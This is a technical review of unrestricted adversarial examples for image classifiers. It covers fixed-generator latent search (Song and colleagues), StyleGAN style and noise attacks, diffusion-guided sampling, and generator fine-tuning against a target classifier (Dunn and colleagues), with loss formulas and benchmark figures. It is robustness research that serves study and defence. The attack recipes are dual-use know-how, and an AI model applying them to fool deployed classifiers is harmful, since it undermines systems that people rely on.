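# Fixed and adaptive generators of unrestricted adversarial examples

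## Unrestricted adversarial examples and the ways an attack can adapt

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns from a large set of labelled images and is usually right on new images of the same kind. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong but a person would easily label correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US standards agency NIST (2025), traces such inputs to work on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding in 2013 that gradient-based optimisation produces them for neural networks.

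Most research since then has looked at real images that an attacker has altered very slightly. An unrestricted adversarial example need not resemble any existing image. Attackers usually make one with a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. Some leave the model unchanged and search for outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Others retrain the model until the classifier gets most of its outputs wrong.

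### Two kinds of adversarial example

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) provides notation that covers both kinds. Let f be the target classifier, the one under attack, and f(x) the label it returns for input x. Let o be an oracle that returns the label people would give, o(x). Its domain O is the set of inputs people can label, which excludes, for example, a patch of static. Let T be a set of real test images with known labels.

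A perturbation-based adversarial example is any x in O for which T contains some image x′ with

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

In words, the classifier labels the original x′ correctly, someone changes x′ by no more than ε, people still see the same thing, and the classifier now gets it wrong. The double bars denote a distance, commonly the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) or the number of pixels that differ (ℓ0). Much of the field still uses this definition. *SDM* (2026), a method for testing robustness, starts from nearly the same condition.

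An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O with

f(x) ≠ o(x).

This definition drops the rest of the longer condition, including T and ε, so every perturbation-based example qualifies. So does any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, which is slightly odd, because "adversarial" then describes what an attacker wants the input for and not the input itself. Song and colleagues illustrate the wider scope with a stop sign. An attacker limited to perturbations can put stickers on an existing sign, while an unrestricted attacker can make a new one in another font or size, as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign.

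Song and colleagues define O as the set of images that look realistic to people. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, use the same definition of an unrestricted adversarial example but let O include any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. For example, a handwritten 7 might be too smeared to pass for a scan from the dataset, though everybody still reads it as a 7. If the classifier labels it a 1, it counts as an adversarial example for Dunn and colleagues but not for Song and colleagues. The broader definition seems more convenient because it allows realism to be measured separately.

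Some recent work defines the term differently. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, say the literature uses it loosely and propose a definition based on a reference image that f classifies correctly. The attacker transforms that image without any distance limit in pixel space. People must give the result the same label as before, f must give it a wrong one, and people's average rating of how modified the image looks may shift by no more than a small tolerance. The definition excludes images made from scratch, which the paper says is for simplicity. It suits the many attacks that recolour or retexture a photograph. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, note that even attacks built on diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator today, have mostly needed a reference image. So two papers that report success rates for "unrestricted" attacks may be counting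 different things.

### Why anyone dropped the limit

The distance limit is partly a convenience. If x is close enough to x′, researchers can assume that both have the same label without asking anyone to check. Attackers have no reason to stay within the limit. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. This is good evidence that the distance limit is a poor model of real attackers, but it is not evidence that they use generative models.

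A classifier can also do very well on the limited test and remain easy to fool. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) note in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a defence against small changes to every pixel gives no protection against small rotations of the image. They wanted a classifier that never makes a confident mistake on any unambiguous input, and they proposed a contest with two sides to measure progress towards it.

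*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. It must answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of clean images, which prevents it from abstaining on everything. Attackers get the source code, the training code and the trained weights, and may submit any image, including photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. A single image breaks the defence if human judges unanimously agree that it shows a bird and the classifier answers "bicycle". Half the prize pool was to go to the first defence that survived 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

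Before the planned two-sided contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that shifts and rotates the image. On the leaderboard in the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a standard network from Google Brain, trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, scored 100% on clean images and 92.2% on the shifted and rotated ones, but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a defence that scored 100% on the clean images and all three attacks. According to a status note of April 2020, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. That contest seems never to have opened, as the last change to the code dates from September 2020, and Good First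 Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, still gives that date.

We can infer little about unrestricted attacks from the perfect score. Brown and colleagues wanted live attackers because they had predicted that fixed attacks would lead to defences that work only against those attacks.

### Who supplies the correct label?

Dropping the limit also creates a difficulty for the attacker, who must know o(x) to show that f(x) ≠ o(x). A perturbed image is assumed to have the same label as its original, but an image generated from scratch has no original. Human judges can label a few hundred images afterward, but an automatic attack needs a label at every step, before any judge sees the result.

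A class-conditional generator avoids this problem. It is a function g(z, y; θ) of a latent code z, which is a list of random numbers; an intended label y, which is the class it should draw; and weights θ, which are fixed by training. The attacker assumes that the output really shows class y. Song and colleagues observe that if the generator were perfect, producing every legitimate image of each class and nothing else, the unrestricted adversarial examples for f would be exactly the outputs with f(g(z, y; θ)) ≠ y. In principle, one could then list them all without consulting anyone.

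Generators sometimes produce images that don't match the intended label. Suppose the intended label y is 3, but people read the image as an 8. If the classifier f returns 8, it is right, but a program that only compares its answer with y records a successful attack. If f returns 5, the image still meets the definition, but only a human judge could show it. Evaluating an attack therefore requires two numbers. The fooling rate is the share of generated inputs to which f gives a label other than the intended one. Label validity is the share of those fooling inputs whose true label, the one people see, matches the intended label. An attack with a fooling rate of 90% and a label validity of 80% yields 72 confirmed examples per hundred generated images.

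The early attacks used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. ("Adversarial" here refers to this rivalry, not to adversarial examples.) The generator turns a latent code z, usually drawn from a normal distribution, into an image g(z). The discriminator d is trained to give real images high scores and generated images low ones. In the Wasserstein version, which Song and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues both build on, the discriminator's loss is E[d(g(z))] − E[d(x)], where E denotes an average and x a real image, plus a penalty that keeps d from changing too steeply. The generator's loss is −E[d(g(z))], which falls as generated images score higher. To control the class, designers feed the label y to the generator and often to the discriminator as well. An auxiliary-classifier GAN adds a component that predicts each image's label,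 and the generator's loss then also falls when that prediction matches y. After training, producing an image takes a single pass through the generator.

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it as a pair of processes that run in opposite directions. The forward process, which needs no learning, gradually adds noise to a real image by the rule xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · n, where n is fresh Gaussian noise and αₜ is a number between 0 and 1, until almost only noise is left. A network then learns to predict the added noise from the noisy image and the step number t. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards, at each step removing part of the predicted noise and usually adding a little fresh noise. Guidance steers this process towards a class.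 Classifier guidance adds, at every step, the gradient of a classifier's confidence in the desired class, which is the direction of change in the image that raises this confidence. Classifier-free guidance instead combines a prediction made with the class label and one made without it, which Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, treat as a form of interpolation.

Classifier guidance already uses a classifier during sampling, so an attacker can substitute the target classifier and supply a wrong label. Attackers also moved from GANs to diffusion models because diffusion models produce better images, according to *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026).

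### Retraining, and what the attacker can see

The usual defense against an attack is adversarial training, in which the defender generates attack examples, labels them correctly, trains the classifier on them, and generates new ones as the classifier changes. According to NIST, training on stronger attacks makes the classifier more resilient but takes more computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean data. The defender already knows the correct label of a perturbed image, but for a generated image has to trust the intended label, as the attacker does. Every generated image that shows the wrong class therefore becomes a mislabelled training example.

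Attacks also differ in what they require the attacker to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. An attacker without white-box access can still build a surrogate classifier, run a white-box attack on it, and hope that the resulting examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but researchers make it to test how a classifier performs in the worst case.

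### How far an attack can adapt to the classifier

Given a class-conditional generator and a target classifier, an attacker can let the classifier influence more or less of the process. It helps to have a number for how close f is to an error. Write f(c | x) for the classifier's score for class c, and let

M(x, y) = f(y | x) − max f(c | x), with the maximum over all classes c other than y.

M is negative when f scores some other label higher than y. Dunn and colleagues use M in their loss for attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

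The least adaptive procedure is to draw and discard. The attacker picks z at random, computes x = g(z, y; θ), and

keeps x if f(x) ≠ y.

The classifier f only filters the generator's images and doesn't influence which ones are generated next. The attack needs only black-box access, but its yield depends entirely on how often f misclassifies the generator's ordinary output. If f errs on one image in a thousand, finding one misclassified image takes about a thousand draws. Dunn and colleagues ran this attack as a baseline and found misclassified images far less often than with a generator tuned to the classifier.

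Latent search uses the classifier to choose the latent code:

minimise M(g(z, y; θ), y) over z, with θ held fixed.

With white-box access, the attacker backpropagates through f and then g to compute the gradient of M with respect to z, and uses it to update z. Song and colleagues attack this way, with extra loss terms to keep the image in the intended class. Each image requires a separate search.

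In a diffusion model there is a whole path from noise to image, and the attacker can bend it along the way. This is guided sampling. Let u be the slightly cleaner image that an ordinary denoising step produces, and y′ the wrong label that the attacker wants. The attack replaces u with

u + s · ∇ log f(y′ | u),

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the image and s sets the strength of the push. Then the sampler goes on to the next step. *ScoreAdv* (2025) follows this pattern, with a denoising step and then a change along the target classifier's gradient. As in latent search, θ stays as it was.

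Finally, the attacker can change the weights:

minimise R(θ) + λ · E[M(g(z, y; θ), y)] over θ.

Here R is the generator's ordinary training loss, which keeps the images realistic, E is the average over random latent codes and labels, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The plain sum is a simplification; Dunn and colleagues, whose attack is of this type, combine the terms differently. If the tuning has worked, the generator can produce adversarial examples from random latent codes, and each further example takes one pass through the network.

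This way of dividing the field also applies beyond GANs. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) sort attacks that involve diffusion models by the model's role. Their categories include a trained generator, a frozen generator whose latent code is changed, and a frozen generator guided by a classifier.

An attack can adapt to the classifier f even when its generator is fixed. Latent search and guided sampling both use f at every step, so if the defender retrains f, the attacker can rerun the search on the new f and may well find different images. Dunn and colleagues reserve the word "adaptive" for attacks that tune the generator's weights, so by their definition latent search is not adaptive. NIST uses the term more broadly, for attacks that take account of the defences in place, which includes a search rerun against a retrained classifier.

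A fixed generator limits the search to its reachable set, which is the set of all images g(z, y; θ) for every z and y at the present θ. If a defender made f correct on that whole set, no latent search could succeed. Tuning the generator changes the set, so the defender would have to start again. This description is fairly exact for a GAN but looser for a diffusion model, because a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step can in principle produce almost any image, though most have a vanishing probability. Guidance changes those probabilities without changing the weights, so it falls somewhere between searching a fixed set and changing the set.

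## The case for a fixed generator with a search over its inputs

The main argument for keeping the generator's weights fixed is that tuning them against the target classifier f can lead the generator to draw the wrong class. When a generator trained only on real images draws a 3 that people read as an 8, its loss usually goes up, whatever label f returns, because f plays no part in its training. In a generator tuned against f, the same image would lower one part of the loss, because f no longer returns 3.

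A fixed generator is also reusable. Song and colleagues trained one on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and used it against three classifiers with different defences. Sharing a generator makes it possible to compare classifiers fairly, because an attacker can measure how far the search has to move in the same latent space before each classifier makes a mistake. If every classifier had its own tuned generator, those distances would be hard to compare.

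The search can still go wrong because it looks for any latent code whose image f mislabels, and the generator produces poor images from some of those codes. Much of the detail in the published attacks is meant to keep the search away from those codes.

### The algorithm of Song and colleagues

The attack starts with an auxiliary-classifier GAN, which Song and colleagues train on all the images in a dataset, including the test images, on the assumption that attackers can collect plenty of data. The attacker picks a class y to draw and a wrong label y′ that f should return. The program then draws a random latent code z⁰ from a normal distribution, sets z = z⁰, and adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce

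L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms.

The first term, L₀ = −log f(y′ | g(z, y; θ)), falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong label y′. An untargeted attack, which accepts any mistake, uses the highest-scoring wrong label as y′.

The second term keeps z near its random start:

L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0),

where m is the number of coordinates in the latent code and r is a small tolerance. Each coordinate can move by r at no cost and pays a penalty beyond that. On MNIST r was 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation of the distribution that z⁰ comes from. Without this term, the search might end at the same image every time.

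The third term, L₂ = −log h(y | g(z, y; θ)), uses the GAN's auxiliary classifier h and falls as h assigns a higher probability to the intended class. Song and colleagues hoped that h and f would make fairly unrelated mistakes, so that h could assign an image to the intended class while f misclassified it. They set λ₂ to zero in every MNIST attack, so those results depend only on the generator and the term that keeps z near z⁰ to keep the digit in its class. On the other two datasets, λ₂ was 100.

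After a fixed number of gradient steps, the program checks whether f returns y′. If so, it keeps the image. Otherwise, it draws a new z⁰ and tries again until an attempt succeeds. The number of steps per attempt ranged from 100, against the certified MNIST classifiers, to 500, against an adversarially trained one.

In a second version of the attack, the program also adds a little trainable noise to the picture:

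g(z, y; θ) + ε · tanh(τ).

Here τ has one entry per pixel value, and the search adjusts it along with z. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than ε, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 elsewhere. The noise lets the search find images slightly different from any the generator can produce on its own. It also connects the two kinds of adversarial example, because the search over τ would be much like an ordinary perturbation attack if g returned stored test images instead of drawing new ones.

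### Why small moves can be enough

Song and colleagues adapt an older explanation of perturbation attacks to show why a search this close to a random starting point can succeed. Suppose f chooses between two classes by the sign of a score s(x), and the score is roughly linear, s(x) ≈ w·x + b, for an image x with n pixel values. Shifting every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). This increase grows in proportion to n, so with thousands of pixels a tiny ε can change the sign of the score.

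The same reasoning applies to the generator and classifier combined. This assumes that the generator always draws the intended class and that f labels the starting image correctly. If s(g(z, y; θ)) is roughly linear in z, with weights q₁ to qₘ, then moving every coordinate by r in the right direction changes the score by r(|q₁| + … + |qₘ|). For a latent code of 100 numbers and r = 0.1, this change is ten times the average size of a weight. A random move of the same size changes the score by only about the size of one weight, because most of the contributions cancel. A directed search can therefore succeed near a starting point even when random draws near it almost always fail.

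The argument is weaker for latent codes than for pixels, since m is usually much smaller than n. It also assumes away the main worry, which is that moving z changes what people see. For imperfect generators, Song and colleagues offer a second argument. They prove that, for matrices with independent random entries of limited size, a small shift in the inputs changes each output on average by at most an amount that rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of outputs. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores, so by analogy a small move in z should disturb the classifier more than the generator. If f then disagrees with the intended label, f is probably the one at fault. This argument deserves little weight, because the weights of a trained network are not independent and a bound on how far f could move is not evidence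 that it moves further than g.

More recent evidence comes from a much larger generator. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes a search over the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with its weights frozen. The target was a detector that separates AI-made images from real ones, so the true label of every generated image was known. In a three-dimensional projection, the starting points that fooled the detector lay among the ordinary random ones rather than in a remote region of the latent space. This suggests that many ordinary starting points have a failure close by, although projecting vectors with 16,384 coordinates into three dimensions can distort the distances between them.

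### What the attack achieved in 2018

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers whose certified defences are mathematically proven to resist small perturbations. They made 1,000 untargeted images of each digit, without added noise. All of the images fooled the classifier because the search loop discards those that don't, so the paper's success rates measure label validity, the share of images that people read as the intended digit. Overall validity was 86.6% against a classifier by Raghunathan and colleagues and 88.8% against one by Kolter and Wong. It was much lower for the digit 1 than for the others, at 48.3% and 57.3%.

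They then attacked an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained on perturbed images. The targeted attack used 100 images for each pair of intended digit and wrong label, and 85.2% of the images kept their intended digit. The best published perturbation attack on the same network had succeeded 10.4% of the time.

The 85.2% and 10.4% figures are not directly comparable, as Song and colleagues say. The 10.4% includes the perturbation attack's failures, while the 85.2% leaves out every search that failed and had to restart. The perturbation attack could make only small changes but could cause any mistake, whereas the latent search had to produce a particular one. The results still show that a network can resist nearly all small changes to real digits and yet mislabel many new digits that people read easily.

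Label validity was 84.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 91.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the classifier sorted by gender. The added noise raised validity to 91.6% on SVHN, lowered it to 86.7% on CelebA, and made almost no difference on MNIST.

None of this invalidates the certificates, because they cover only images close to a test image. A certificate for a test image x′ proves that f labels x correctly whenever no pixel of x differs from x′ by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kolter and Wong's classifier has such a certificate for 94.2% of the MNIST test images, so perturbation attacks of that size can succeed on at most 5.8% of them. For Raghunathan and colleagues' classifier, the limit is 35.0%.

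A newly drawn digit will normally fall outside all of these boxes. If a stroke extends one pixel further left than in x′, that pixel may change from black to white, a distance of about 1. Dunn and colleagues checked ten images from their tuned generator and found none closer than 0.838 to a training image. A perturbation attack can also leave the boxes. With ε raised to 0.2, it succeeded 83.5% of the time against Kolter and Wong's classifier, but the changes were easy to see.

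### Searching near a real input

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start from a real input instead of a random code. They train a Wasserstein GAN and then an inverter, a second network that maps an image to a latent code from which the generator can approximately reproduce it. The inverter maps a real image x to a code z′, and the attack searches for the code closest to z′ whose generated image f labels differently from x.

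The search uses no gradients. It draws 5,000 random codes very close to z′, passes their images to f, and widens the range by 0.01 if no label changes. Once some labels change, it keeps whichever of those codes is closest to z′. Another version starts with a wide range and narrows it by repeated halving, which gave similar results about four times as fast. Because the method needs only the target model's outputs, Zhao and colleagues could use it on a random forest (a vote among decision trees, which has no gradients) and, with a text generator, on Google Translate.

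They also used it to compare classifiers. Over 100 test digits, the search had to move an average of 1.24 in latent space to fool a random forest (90.45% accuracy) and 1.61 to fool LeNet, an early neural network (98.71% accuracy). The distance was larger for LeNet on 78% of the digits. When people saw both altered digits beside the original, they judged the one that fooled the random forest to be closer to it 87% of the time, so a larger latent distance seems to correspond to a more visible change. Across 80 neural networks of different sizes and training, the average distance rose with test accuracy.

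This is good support for the claim about equal footing, but a measure that follows accuracy so closely may add little where labelled test data already exist. The measure is more useful without labels, since the search never uses them. The distances also depend on the generator, and a different one might reverse the ranking of two similar classifiers.

The missing labels are also a weakness. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small enough move leaves the true class unchanged, but concede that a large one can change it. To make a classifier return "tower" for photographs of churches, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. Some people would probably call that last picture a tower too.

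Current attacks often use the same idea with better components. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the frozen encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion. The encoder turns a real image into a latent code, gradient steps change the code to fool a surrogate classifier, and the decoder turns it back into an image. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe a related family that began with DiffAttack. These attacks run a diffusion model's sampling backwards to find a latent code for a real image, then send the classifier's gradient back through the sampling steps to change that code. One of DiffAttack's extra loss terms preserves the picture's structure.

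### Controlling style and fine detail

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) object in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that, in Song and colleagues' method, small changes to z can produce large changes in the image, and the attacker can't control what changes. Their attack uses StyleGAN, which converts z into style variables that adjust the image at each of the generator's 18 layers. StyleGAN also adds separate random noise at each layer, which affects only fine detail. In a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, the style variables of the top layers control the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle control the furniture, and those at the bottom control colours and materials.

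The attack leaves z alone and changes the style variables v, the noise variables η, or both. Each update to the style has the form

v ← v − α · sign(∇J),

where J is the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label, the gradient is with respect to v, and α is a step size of about 0.004. The update for η is the same with a larger step. For an untargeted attack, Poursaeed and colleagues aim at the label that f considers least likely, which worked better than simply pushing away from the right one. They stop as soon as f makes the mistake, usually after 2 to 10 steps, or 3 to 15 when the attacker wants a specific label. By restricting the updates to some of the layers, the attacker can change the viewpoint, the objects or the colours. The attack can also begin from a real photograph, after a preliminary search for style and noise variables that reproduce it.

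Changes to the noise were barely visible and usually took fewer steps. Changes to the style could alter the pose or even add and remove objects. Poursaeed and colleagues also tested an ImageNet classifier with a certified defence on 800 of their images. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on the noise-based ones and 21.7% on the style-based ones. They call the defence broken, but this is too strong for the same reason as on MNIST: the certificate covers only perturbations below a set ℓ2 distance.

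They also argue that forcing f and the auxiliary classifier to disagree lowers the quality of Song and colleagues' images. That may be true for SVHN and CelebA, but the term that forces the disagreement had a weight of zero on MNIST.

*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reuses some of the same researchers' ideas, training classifiers with the style and noise attack. StyleGAN also remains common in software testing. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses it rather than diffusion models, which need more computation and don't separate image features as cleanly.

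### Does the generator cover enough?

The main objection to Song and colleagues' attack, raised by Dunn and colleagues, is that the search cannot leave the generator's reachable set. That set may be smaller than it looks, because GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which they learn only part of the variety in their training data. If f makes its mistakes on the missing part, no search will find them.

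*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) raises similar objections to an attack that searches the latent space of StyleGAN2. The latent code has far fewer dimensions than the image, the code for a real photograph doesn't reproduce the photograph exactly, and a generator of faces is no use for attacking a classifier of anything else. To address these problems, the paper doubles the number of dimensions that the search can use.

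The usual reply is that the limit comes from the current generator, not the method. An attacker can keep the search and replace the generator. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2017 that more advanced GANs could be "directly incorporated" into their framework.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested something close to this. They ran the same search with three generators: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into latent codes and restore them; a GAN; and Stable Diffusion, adapted to each dataset but not to the classifier. The search was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising latent codes, combines them in pairs and adds random changes. Each generator supplied 100 starting images, and the search ran for up to 250 rounds on those that f labelled correctly. The table shows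 how many ended as misclassified images in which two people could still recognise the intended class. The first number in each cell is for small random changes to the code and the second for changes ten times larger.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2 / 36 | 5 / 42 | 6 / 12 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 7 / 8 | 5 / 15 | 15 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 | 29 / 37 |
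| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 / 9 | 23 / 23 | 39 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 21 / 15 | 36 / 44 | 65 / 63 |

On complex photographs the diffusion model clearly did better. On digits it did worse than the GAN with the larger changes, perhaps because Stable Diffusion was trained on colour pictures and had to adapt to small grey ones. Which generator is better therefore depends on the images. The counts are also only an indirect test of coverage. Each search stopped at its first failure, so a generator that covered more kinds of failure might not score any higher. The VAE's low numbers on ImageNet also partly reflect that f recognised very few of its starting images.

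A larger generator can be harder to search, too. With a diffusion model, the gradient must pass back through every sampling step to reach the starting noise. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) reports that full backpropagation carried the classifier's signal poorly over that distance, and proposes a shortcut through a single step. Searches that don't use gradients avoid this problem. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses two of them as baselines, one that mixes StyleGAN codes from neighbouring classes and one that recombines and mutates the latents of Stable Diffusion.

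Other recent results suggest that even modest generators can produce many images that confuse a classifier. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched a small conditional GAN for such images of MNIST digits, using a classifier that was over 99% accurate. With the better of two scoring rules, 35% of the 1.5 million images generated during the search counted as attacks. On CIFAR-10 the best rate was 75%. These rates are not comparable with those of Song and colleagues, because they include the search's failed attempts and because the paper also counts images as attacks when the classifier's top two labels nearly tie. The number of attacks varied by digit, with more than 50,000 each for 3, 4 and 5 and fewer than 15,000 for 6 and 9.

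The clearest recent evidence comes from *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026), which takes up Song and colleagues' setting without access to the classifier's weights. The method fits a statistical model to the scores of the latent codes tried so far, then picks new codes both inside the region where the model predicts the classifier will fail and near that region's edge. Each attack could query the classifier up to 650 times and had to make it output a particular wrong label.

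Random draws found an average of 1.2 successes per 650 queries on an ordinary MNIST classifier, 10.9 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and 15.3 on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. The directed search found about 174, 203 and 115, respectively. So failures can be rare in a generator's ordinary output and still be easy to find with a directed search, as expected from the linear argument. However, these counts are based on the intended labels, and some of the images may show something else.

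How the search moves through the latent space also matters. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared two ways of searching a StyleGAN while keeping its codes near the average, where the images tend to look better. Mixing pairs of codes and moving toward the classifier's decision boundary found more faults than random sampling, and the images were more varied and more often valid.

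Together these results make the objection less pressing for a classifier that doesn't change, because the search seems to run out of queries long before it has found all the failures. The objection remains for a classifier that does change. A better generator has a larger reachable set, but that set is still fixed while the defender trains on it. Gibson and colleagues leave training on the images they found to future work.

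## The case for tuning the generator to the classifier

A latent search can only find images that its generator can produce, but tuning the weights θ changes which images those are. After an update, the same latent code z and intended label y give a slightly different image, and an attacker can choose updates that move the images towards ones f currently misclassifies. If the defender retrains f, the attacker can tune θ again.

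Tuning also makes further examples easy to produce. Once the attacker has tuned the weights, each new image takes one pass through the generator and no further access to f. A defender might want such a generator too, since a large random sample of f's mistakes is more informative than a few and can serve as training data.

All of this depends on a generator being able to fool f most of the time while still producing images of the intended class, which was the main difficulty in 2019.

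### Two losses that pull in opposite directions

Dunn and colleagues start from a class-conditional GAN and add one term to the generator's loss. For an untargeted attack, this term, l_untargeted, is the margin M: f's score for the intended label minus its highest score for any other. For a targeted attack, in which f should return a particular wrong label t for the generated image x, the term is

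l_targeted = max f(c | x) − f(t | x), with the maximum over all classes c other than t.

This is negative only when t scores higher than every other label. The scores are the raw outputs of the classifier f, so they can take any value. Tuning updates the generator and the discriminator but leaves f unchanged.

The ordinary GAN loss has to stay in the training objective because it keeps each image realistic and matched to its intended label y. If y is no longer the correct label for the image, the attack term stops measuring mistakes by f.

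Dunn and colleagues found that simply minimising the sum of the ordinary loss and the attack term cripples training. To see why, they computed the gradient of each term with respect to the generator's weights at every training step and measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They say its size would rarely exceed 0.001 for two random directions in a space this large. When training started from random weights, the cosine drifted towards −1.

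Part of that drift would appear in any joint training that converges. At a minimum of the sum of two losses, their gradients cancel, so the cosine between them is exactly −1 (unless both are zero). A value near −1 therefore shows that training is close to a compromise, but not whether the compromise is good. The images are better evidence that it was poor, because they looked worse than those from the procedure that Dunn and colleagues adopted instead.

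Some conflict is also unavoidable if f is accurate. The ordinary loss is lowest when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones. On such images f would err about as often as on real test images, perhaps once in a hundred. A generator that fools f most of the time must therefore produce a different mix of images from the real data, and a good enough discriminator could detect the difference. Each image might still look real, since the generator could, for example, draw only realistic sevens of a very unusual kind.

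The remedy was to train the GAN in the ordinary way first and add the attack term afterwards. Realistic images are thought to fill a small, connected region of image space, whereas adversarial examples seem to lie close to nearly every point in it. A generator that starts in the realistic region should therefore find adversarial images nearby. With pretraining, the two gradients conflicted much less, though some of the improvement could mean that the tuned generators had not yet reached the point where the two terms balance. The attacker can also download a pretrained GAN and skip the part of training that takes the most computation.

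### A loss that eases off once the image fools the classifier

A plain sum has another weakness. An image that f already gets badly wrong can lower the sum further by becoming even more wrong, which is of no use to the attacker and may damage the picture. Dunn and colleagues replace the sum with a product, computed separately for each image:

l_finetune = s(l_ordinary) · s(l_attack),

where l_attack is either of the two attack terms and

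s(l) = 1 + exp(l) if l ≤ 0, and s(l) = 2 + l otherwise.

The two pieces of s meet smoothly at l = 0, where both have value 2 and slope 1. The function is a straight line above zero and flattens towards 1 as l decreases below zero.

If l_attack = 3, meaning that f still prefers the intended label by a margin of 3, then s = 2 + 3 = 5 and the slope is 1. If l_attack = −3, meaning that f gets the image wrong by the same margin, then s = 1 + e⁻³ ≈ 1.05 and the slope is e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. For the same level of realism, the push to make the image more adversarial is about a twentieth as strong in the second case. The attack part of a batch's update therefore comes mostly from images that don't yet fool f.

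The multiplication changes the realism part too. Write a for the ordinary loss, b for the attack loss, and s′ for the slope of s. By the product rule, the gradient of the whole is

s′(a) · s(b) · ∇a + s(a) · s′(b) · ∇b.

For a given a, the weight of the attack gradient relative to the realism gradient is proportional to s′(b)/s(b), shown in the last column below.

| Attack loss b | s(b) | Slope s′(b) | s′(b)/s(b) |
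|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (f still correct) | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −3 (f wrong) | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A plain sum would keep this ratio constant. The product gives the attack the most weight when the image is at the decision boundary, where a small change decides the outcome, and about a tenth of that weight when f is already wrong by 3.

The design suits the attack term better than the realism term. In the attack term, zero is the point at which f's prediction changes. A Wasserstein discriminator's scores have no such natural zero, because adding a constant to all of them leaves the discriminator's loss unchanged. The constant does shift the point at which s flattens, so the realism term's effect on the generator could weaken too early or too late.

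Even with the product, the attack gradient tended to dominate. The share of misclassified images climbed quickly to almost 100%, and the images became noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore added an attack rate μ. Each training step uses l_finetune with probability μ and otherwise uses the ordinary loss alone. In the main experiments μ was 0.1, so about nine steps in ten did not use f. A higher μ gives more images that fool f, but the images are less realistic.

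### What the tuned generators achieved

On MNIST, Dunn and colleagues attacked five classifiers with certified defences. They tuned one generator for each of the ten possible wrong labels and an eleventh for untargeted attacks. They drew images from each generator and kept those that the classifier mislabelled as wanted, stopping after 200 images or 100 seconds for each pair of intended and wrong labels. For one pair, zeros meant to be classified as ones, they found no images in that time.

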